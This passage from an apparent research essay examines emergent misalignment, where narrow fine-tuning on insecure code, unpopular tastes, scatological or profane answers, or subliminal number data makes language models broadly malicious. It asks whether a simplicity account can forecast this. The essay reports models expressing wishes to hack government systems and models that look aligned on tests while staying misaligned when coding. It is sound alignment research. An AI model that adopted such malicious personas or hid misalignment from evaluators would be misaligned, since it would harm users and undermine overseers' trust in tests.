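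The models may also have become less coherent. When Terry asked them to explain their most extreme answers, they sometimes justified the answer, but other times they contradicted it or wrote nonsense. After rating gay marriage at 1, the Southern model once replied, "My response should have been a 9". The spread in the ratings could therefore be mostly noise. Terry adds that different training settings or prompts might have produced a clearer pattern.

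The data may also have been poor evidence of a Southern author, because a real person is unlikely to have 99 favourite teams. Questions about food, accent or home town could have shown whether the Southern model had learned a regional character. If it hadn't, the experiment couldn't test whether such a character includes political beliefs.

### Unpopular tastes

A prediction about aesthetic taste was more successful. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, noticed that models misaligned by training on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking often liked music, buildings and art that most people dislike. If bad taste and malice belong to one character, training on bad taste alone should produce malice.

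Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to answer open questions about taste with unpopular preferences. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the original evaluations. Training on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and just as strongly, caused notably less misalignment. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the replies expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The popular and unpopular replies both stated opinions, so learning to state opinions can't explain the difference in misalignment, though it might in Terry's experiment.

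This is the clearest case with harmless data in which someone predicted a shared trait. Woodruff based the prediction on an observed association, however, and did not estimate the description length of any change. The shared trait may not be malice. One reader pointed out that the model might have learned to give unpopular answers, since most misaligned answers are unpopular too. "Say what most people dislike" is about as short as "be malicious", so description length does little to help choose between them. The reader suggested asking the model about views that are unpopular but well-meaning, such as advice against following your passion when choosing a career. A contrarian character should agree with them, while a malicious one should prefer whichever advice does more harm.

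### Scatological answers

In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano on 200 correct, harmless answers that mentioned excrement. For example, a user asks what might be found on a pavement and the assistant says dog poo. Bostock then asked the model each of the eight standard questions 200 times. Harmful answers were rare but much more common than before fine-tuning, and some had nothing to do with excrement, such as one that expressed a wish to hack into government systems. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers to the same training questions didn't have as large an effect.

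The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the scatological answers were harder to predict. Training on them began at a loss of about 8.7 bits, against 4.3 for the ordinary answers, and both runs ended near 1.4, so the scatological run reduced the loss about two and a half times as much. A larger change to the model might cause more misalignment regardless of what the answers were about.

A follow-up, *will non dual crap cause emergent misalignment*, gives some evidence against that explanation. It reworded the same answers in mystical language, so that a farmer spreading manure became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". Training on these answers started at an even higher loss, about 10 bits, but caused less misalignment. This suggests that the amount of surprise in the data doesn't by itself determine how much misalignment results, though the evidence is thin because there was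 only one run of each kind.

Bostock was surprised by the result, and every explanation came afterwards. One reader suggested that assistant training is fragile because pretraining text contains little like it, so any unusual data can undo it. Another suggested that the model learned from pretraining how assistants talk, so it treats these answers as ones a normal assistant couldn't give. On this account, becoming the well-known evil version of a chatbot explains the data with a smaller update than giving up the assistant character altogether. The second reader was worried that both explanations seemed plausible even though they start from opposite assumptions.

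The second explanation is close to the simplicity account, and a casual test gave it a little support. The reader sampled about 30 answers from DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a model without assistant training, and most resembled ordinary assistant replies, so a return to the pretrained model would not be enough to explain many harmful answers. But nobody measured the size of either update, so the claim that the evil chatbot is nearer remains an after-the-fact explanation.

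Training on swearing gives a similar puzzle. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* set out to test whether data that break a model's usual style without being immoral would also cause misalignment. They did, but the misalignment was of a different kind, which is a problem for the strict version, in which both kinds of data select the same character. The difference is easy to explain afterwards by saying that swearing selects a rude character and insecure code a malicious one.

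### Colours passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait through number sequences, and it can pick up a manner of speaking along with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of students that learn to like cats and also reply with cat puns.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured which other preferences move along with the teacher's. In one set of experiments, they told a teacher that it loved one of 30 colours, trained a student on numbers the teacher generated, and recorded how much more likely the student became to name each of the 30 as its favourite. Related colours usually rose together. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's probability of naming green more than its probability of naming emerald. They examined 900 cases covering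 colours, animals and cities, several models, and other kinds of training text. In 75% of these cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 56% of the 900, an answer from the same group did, such as another shade of red.

The effects became more specific during training. After 43 steps, students of almost all the colour teachers had changed in the same way. The effective number of separate patterns was 1.09 at that point and 4.74 by step 471. When the teacher's favourite colour was vermilion, the student's preferences for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion had risen by similar amounts at step 50. By the end of training, the log-probability of red had risen by 15.7 bits, scarlet by 9.0 and vermilion by only 0.2.

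A simplicity account can explain this last result. Red is a much more common word than vermilion, so it has a shorter code, and if the numbers fit both about equally well, training should favour red. But Zhao and Zhong didn't predict this from code lengths, and the same reasoning fails for blue. The starting model gave blue 88.5% of the probability among the 30 colours, yet after 43 steps blue had become less likely with 29 of the 30 teachers.

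The early fall in the preference for blue may have nothing to do with the teachers. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences shift even when students train on numbers from a teacher with no preference, and that the preferences with the highest starting probability fluctuate most. Experiments on trait bundling therefore need a control run in which the teacher has no trait. Otherwise, a shift that happens in every run can be mistaken for part of a bundle.

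Zhao and Zhong found a measurement that could have predicted some of the bundles. They recorded how the instruction to love a colour changed the teacher's activations, then added a weaker version of that change to the student before training. The resulting changes in the student's answers correlated with the later effects of training at 0.35 to 0.81 across 12 settings. The measurement uses only the starting model, but it tests which way a vector shifts the answers, not how many bits it takes to describe the vector. Blank and colleagues found that students learn the teacher's vector whether or not its trait shows up in their answers, so the vector's description length alone can't predict which traits a student will show.

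## Whether simplicity explanations can be tested in advance

In most experiments so far, researchers explained why a change was the simplest only after seeing what the model had learned. Terry's sports prediction, which failed, is one of the few exceptions. An explanation given afterwards may be right, but no result could disprove it if "simplest" just means whatever the model learned.

### Opposite results from one dataset

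When Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32B Qwen model on insecure code, an adapter produced some broad misalignment and full fine-tuning produced almost none. Someone could explain the adapter's result by saying that the model already represents malice as a single trait, and that limiting it to Python requires an extra condition. They could explain the full fine-tuning result by saying that flawed code is common in pretraining text, so a habit of writing it takes few bits to specify, while general malice requires overriding assistant training on every subject.

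The two runs share a starting model and a dataset, so any description length that depends only on those is the same in both. Although both explanations sound reasonable, one of them is wrong unless the length also depends on the type of update, a factor missing from both.

The original team also trained models to continue number sequences, using replies full of numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The team could show misalignment only when the test questions and answers had a similar form to the training data, a result that Owain Evans, the study's last author, discussed in an interview with Filan (2025). A simplicity explanation might be that a short rule is enough to limit misalignment to an unusual format. Yet Python code also has a distinctive format, and GPT-4o's misalignment spread well beyond it. Unless someone measures the length of the rule for each format, calling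 one short and the other long only restates the results.

A simplicity account could also explain a rise, a fall or no change in misalignment with longer training. Filan asked whether more training on insecure code would raise misalignment towards 95% or lower it as the model learned to be malicious only about code. Evans replied that several passes through the data had made little difference in the one experiment they ran, and suggested that once a model almost always writes insecure code, the data give it little more to learn. Under a simplicity account, a rise would mean that training was still approaching the broad solution, and a fall would mean that limiting malice to code had finally become worth the added complexity.

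The word "simple" can also support opposite forecasts. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi remarked that becoming broadly evil seems a bigger departure from the assistant's usual personality than becoming slightly evil. If "simple" means a small departure, the effects of fine-tuning should have stayed narrow. Evans answered that an assistant who is malicious about Python and ethical about everything else would be a very strange character, with little precedent in pretraining text. This defines simplicity by which character is more probable, so testing it would also test author inference.

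### Whether an explanation after the fact can still help

A defender of the account can reply that many good explanations are proposed after the results are known. An account may be useful if it connects separate results and suggests what to measure next.

To tie results together, a simplicity explanation should use the same description lengths each time. Kaczér and colleagues removed most of the general misalignment with 270 benign examples. If a broad solution again loses 20 bits on each benign example, this suggests a medical gate of at most about 5,400 bits. In the 2025 medical-advice experiments, the model was still broadly misaligned when five sixths of the data was benign. If that dataset had about 6,000 examples, 5,000 of them were benign, and by the same calculation the gate must be longer than 100,000 bits. The models and benign data differed, so the two lengths needn't match. But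 a gate nearly 20 times longer in one study explains the difference in results only if someone measures the gate's length.

The account has done better at suggesting measurements. Few people would have compared the norms of the broad and narrow solutions, as Turner and Soligo did, without some idea of simplicity. But a measurement tests an account only if some possible result would count against it. Norm and KL divergence ranked the two solutions in opposite orders, and the account didn't specify beforehand which measure mattered.

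Some explanations offered after the fact can still be tested. In the *Peer Review File*, a referee argued that the insecure-code result wasn't surprising, because earlier research had found a single direction in models' activations that controls refusal of harmful requests. Narrow training could therefore switch refusal off everywhere. If so, a model trained on insecure code should behave like one jailbroken to stop refusing. The team had compared the two and found that the jailbroken GPT-4o complied with harmful requests far more often but rarely gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

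The team had also considered whether training on human preferences caused the effect, but rejected this after finding misalignment in models without such training. Both explanations came late, but each had a consequence researchers could check.

### What researchers expected

Evans knows of no theory that predicted emergent misalignment. The team came across it while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. Models trained on insecure code rated their own alignment low, so Jan Betley, the lead author, asked them unrelated questions. Evans was sceptical at first and thought fine-tuning might simply have broken the model. In the post *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, a member of the team calls the discovery very lucky.

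Before releasing the result, the team surveyed AI and AI safety researchers. Evans told Filan that they "really did not predict this kind of thing". He later told 80,000 Hours that the survey was small and that the team asked for predictions without revealing that they had a surprising result. His descriptions omit the number of respondents and the wording of the questions, so it's hard to judge how unlikely the respondents thought the result was.

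The survey is still some evidence that broad misalignment doesn't obviously follow from a preference for simplicity. That preference is an old idea, and most respondents had presumably heard of it. The result looked more predictable to some people once they knew it. One of the journal's referees found the jump from insecure code to hatred of humanity very surprising, while another thought that earlier findings readily explained it.

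### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, researchers fix a measure of description length before the narrow fine-tuning and use the starting model to compute it for solutions they have named. They also state the order they predict and the result that would prove them wrong.

Researchers can't measure the description length of an update until someone has made it. To compare possible solutions in advance, they can train a separate copy of the starting model to reach each one, using data that make clear what the model should do elsewhere. They can then measure the lengths without seeing what the ambiguous data would teach the model. Lovering and colleagues did something similar when they trained a model on each feature alone.

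Researchers also have to decide in advance how they will measure misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B seemed to become misaligned after training on several benign datasets. When the team read the answers, they found that the usual method had counted several kinds of response as misaligned that don't fit the definition of emergent misalignment. Without a fixed rule for such answers, a researcher could choose whichever count fits their forecast.

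The benchmark from Domingues and colleagues already has suitable benign controls and out-of-domain questions. They note that supporters of rival accounts have used different combinations of data, models and training methods, so nobody can test the accounts against one another. A fair test should therefore collect forecasts from every account for the same training runs.

### A test with bad advice about houseplants

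Suppose researchers write 6,000 questions about houseplants and pair each with subtly bad advice that would kill the plant. They name three solutions the model could learn: giving harmful advice about everything, about any plant or animal in the user's care, or about houseplants only.

For each solution, they write a training set covering many subjects, with good or bad replies as the solution requires. They train adapters on each set and compress them. The length of a solution is the size of the smallest file that makes the model behave as required on 90% of new questions. Because they score behaviour instead of exact wording, this length leaves out most of the information needed to encode style. Here are made-up results for three starting models.

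| Starting model | Everything | Plants and animals | Houseplants only | Forecast after training on houseplants alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 bytes | 420 bytes | 500 bytes | Harmful advice on most subjects |
| B | 450 bytes | 380 bytes | 520 bytes | Harmful advice about plants and pets |
| C | 480 bytes | 460 bytes | 350 bytes | Harmful advice about houseplants only |

Gradient descent may mix the solutions, so the safest forecast is a ranking of the models. The houseplant solution is 200 bytes longer than the broadest one in model A, 70 bytes longer in B and 130 bytes shorter in C. After training on the original 6,000 questions, A should therefore give the most misaligned answers to general questions and C the fewest. If the order is reversed, this version of the account is wrong, and its supporters can't defend it by switching to KL divergence.

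A random guess would put three models in the right order one time in six, but six models only one time in 720, so the researchers should use more than three. They should also build each solution several times, because gradient descent may not find the smallest file. If repeated builds differ by 100 bytes, the 70-byte gap in model B is too small to support a forecast.

Even if the predicted order is correct, it could have another cause, such as model size. The researchers could change the length directly by first teaching a copy of model A to tell houseplant questions from other questions. If this cuts the houseplant file from 500 bytes to 250, the copy should become less misaligned on general questions than the original does.

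Researchers could also write a second set of fatal replies based on popular myths about plant care, which a well-meaning adviser might believe. If the lengths were the same for both sets, the main accounts would predict different results.

| Comparison | Measured length | Author inference | Similarity between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or honest myths | Equal spread | More malice after sabotage | Equal spread |
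| Before or after learning to sort questions | Less spread afterwards, if the narrow file shrinks | Little difference | Less spread afterwards, if the activations move apart |
| Subjects that change most | Those covered by the shortest solution | Those where such an adviser would do harm | Those closest to houseplants |

The myths separate author inference from the length and similarity accounts. Those two are harder to separate from each other, because teaching the model to sort questions would probably change both length and similarity. To tell them apart, the researchers would need a model in which the broadest solution has the shortest file even though general questions look very different from the houseplant ones.

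### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

No one has run a test like this, but in *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of fine-tuning can be predicted in advance. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will make one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or power-seeking, clearly more common.

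To find the answer, they gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions about that misbehaviour, 20 times each, before and after training. A case counted as a yes if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often after training, and if the increase was larger than harmless training usually causes in that model. The final test had 426 cases, which paired the five most capable models with nine datasets that the forecaster had not seen in its own training. The answer was yes in 95 cases.

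The main score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a forecaster gives a higher estimate to a random yes case than to a random no case, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every yes above every no scores 1. The 95 yes cases and 331 no cases form 31,445 pairs, so a score of 0.80 means that about 25,000 pairs are in the right order. Only the order matters, so halving every estimate would not change the score.

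Frontier models did poorly when asked directly to predict the target model's behaviour, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65 after reading 100 training examples and a description of that model. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45. Three frontier models improved to between 0.72 and 0.76 when they also saw how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data.

Chen and colleagues did better with a small statistical model that combines four signals:

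- $\alpha$, how often this misbehaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- $\gamma$, how coherently and deliberately the dataset pushes towards this misbehaviour, as scored by language models that inspect the data.
- $B$, the dataset's highest $\gamma$ score for any misbehaviour.
- $b$, how often the target model misbehaves in this way before fine-tuning.

With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the estimated probability $p$ satisfies

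$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha - 0.50\,\gamma + 2.40\,B - 0.19\,b.$$

If all four signals are average, $p$ is 12%. If $\gamma$ and $B$ are both one standard deviation above average, $p$ rises to 48%. This forecaster scored 0.80.

$B$ and $\gamma$ are almost the same signal (their correlation is 0.97), and removing either one alone doesn't lower the score. The large weight on $B$ therefore may not mean that the forecaster relies mostly on how coherently the data push towards any misbehaviour. Removing both shows how much reading the data contributes to the score.

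| Signals | AUROC on all cases | AUROC within one kind of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ only | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| $\alpha$ and $b$ | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| $\alpha$, $B$ and $b$ | 0.802 | 0.800 |

Removing $\alpha$ from the full set lowers the score the most, to 0.655. Much of the overall success therefore comes from knowing which misbehaviours usually increase. The forecaster can't tell from this which datasets are dangerous, and needs to read them to find out.

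The test may also be easier than it looks, because four of the nine datasets contained no planted misbehaviour and a forecaster could do fairly well just by telling clean data from flawed data. All the training sets had about 1,000 examples, and the multiple-choice questions are only a proxy for how a model behaves in conversation.

### Which account the forecaster supports

None of the four signals measures description length. Coherence is related to it, because one consistent flaw is shorter to describe than many unrelated ones. But a consistent flaw shortens the broad and narrow solutions by the same amount, so coherence doesn't indicate how long the gate is, and the simplicity account's distinctive claim is about the gate.

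Author inference fits the main signal more naturally, since a deliberate and consistent flaw is better evidence of a bad author than scattered mistakes. Chen and colleagues designed $B$ with a broad misaligned persona in mind. But the signal would also work if coherent data simply trained a behaviour more strongly and the change carried over to similar prompts. The benchmark doesn't compare datasets that are equally coherent but imply different authors, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

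The forecaster's predictions also depend little on the starting model, which is central to the simplicity account. Three of its signals are the same for every target model, and $b$ has only a small effect. In the training cases, differences between datasets explained 33% of the variation in outcomes and differences between models explained 19%. Another 40% came from how particular models responded to particular datasets, although some of this is noise. If description lengths relative to the starting model matter, they should help to explain that 40%.

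Researchers could test this by adding the measured gap between the narrow and broad solutions to the current forecaster as a fifth signal. For a fixed dataset, the forecaster has an average AUROC of 0.84, and reading the data doesn't improve on what $\alpha$ and $b$ achieve. A higher score on new models would be evidence for the simplicity account, while no improvement would count against this measure of length. The method would take too much compute for routine screening, because each forecast requires fine-tuning the target model several times.

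A signal that predicts misalignment needn't identify its cause, either. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove 244 of 1,000 ordinary conversations from a training set and compared this with removing 244 at random. The targeted removal led to less misalignment than the random removal in Qwen3.5-4B, but more in GPT-4.1.

### What rival accounts would have forecast

For the original experiment, someone judging by similarity would have expected little change, because questions about dinner parties look nothing like requests for Python code. That forecast would have been right for most of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested and wrong for GPT-4o. Someone relying on simplicity couldn't have made a forecast without choosing a measure of description length.

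Author inference depends on whether the model understands the data. Evans suggested to 80,000 Hours that weaker models may not notice the security flaw or realise that the user is unaware of it, and so may not treat the code as malicious. This explanation came after the results, but researchers could easily use it to make a forecast. They could ask each starting model to find the flaws, and predict more misalignment after fine-tuning in the models that find them.

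*Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* predicts that more explicit norm violations during fine-tuning will cause more misalignment. However, OpenAI measured slightly more misalignment after fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice than on obviously wrong advice, though the difference may come from the grader.

An explanation also doesn't need a measure of simplicity. In *Emergent Misalignment*, an April talk, Evans (2025) suggested that training rewards malice in one domain while nothing offsets it elsewhere. This correctly implies that benign data from other domains should help, but it doesn't explain why a simple formatting instruction contained misalignment in Saxena's experiments, which had no benign data.

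Evans also made a cautious forecast in the 2025 interview. Filan suggested that mixing insecure code with normal answers to normal questions would reduce bad behaviour elsewhere. Evans warned that the model might then look aligned on ordinary tests but remain misaligned when coding, and his colleagues later found this pattern in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Evans had reasoned from an earlier experiment, in which models trained to write insecure code only after a trigger were misaligned only when the trigger was present. He didn't need to estimate the length of any change or the probability of any character.
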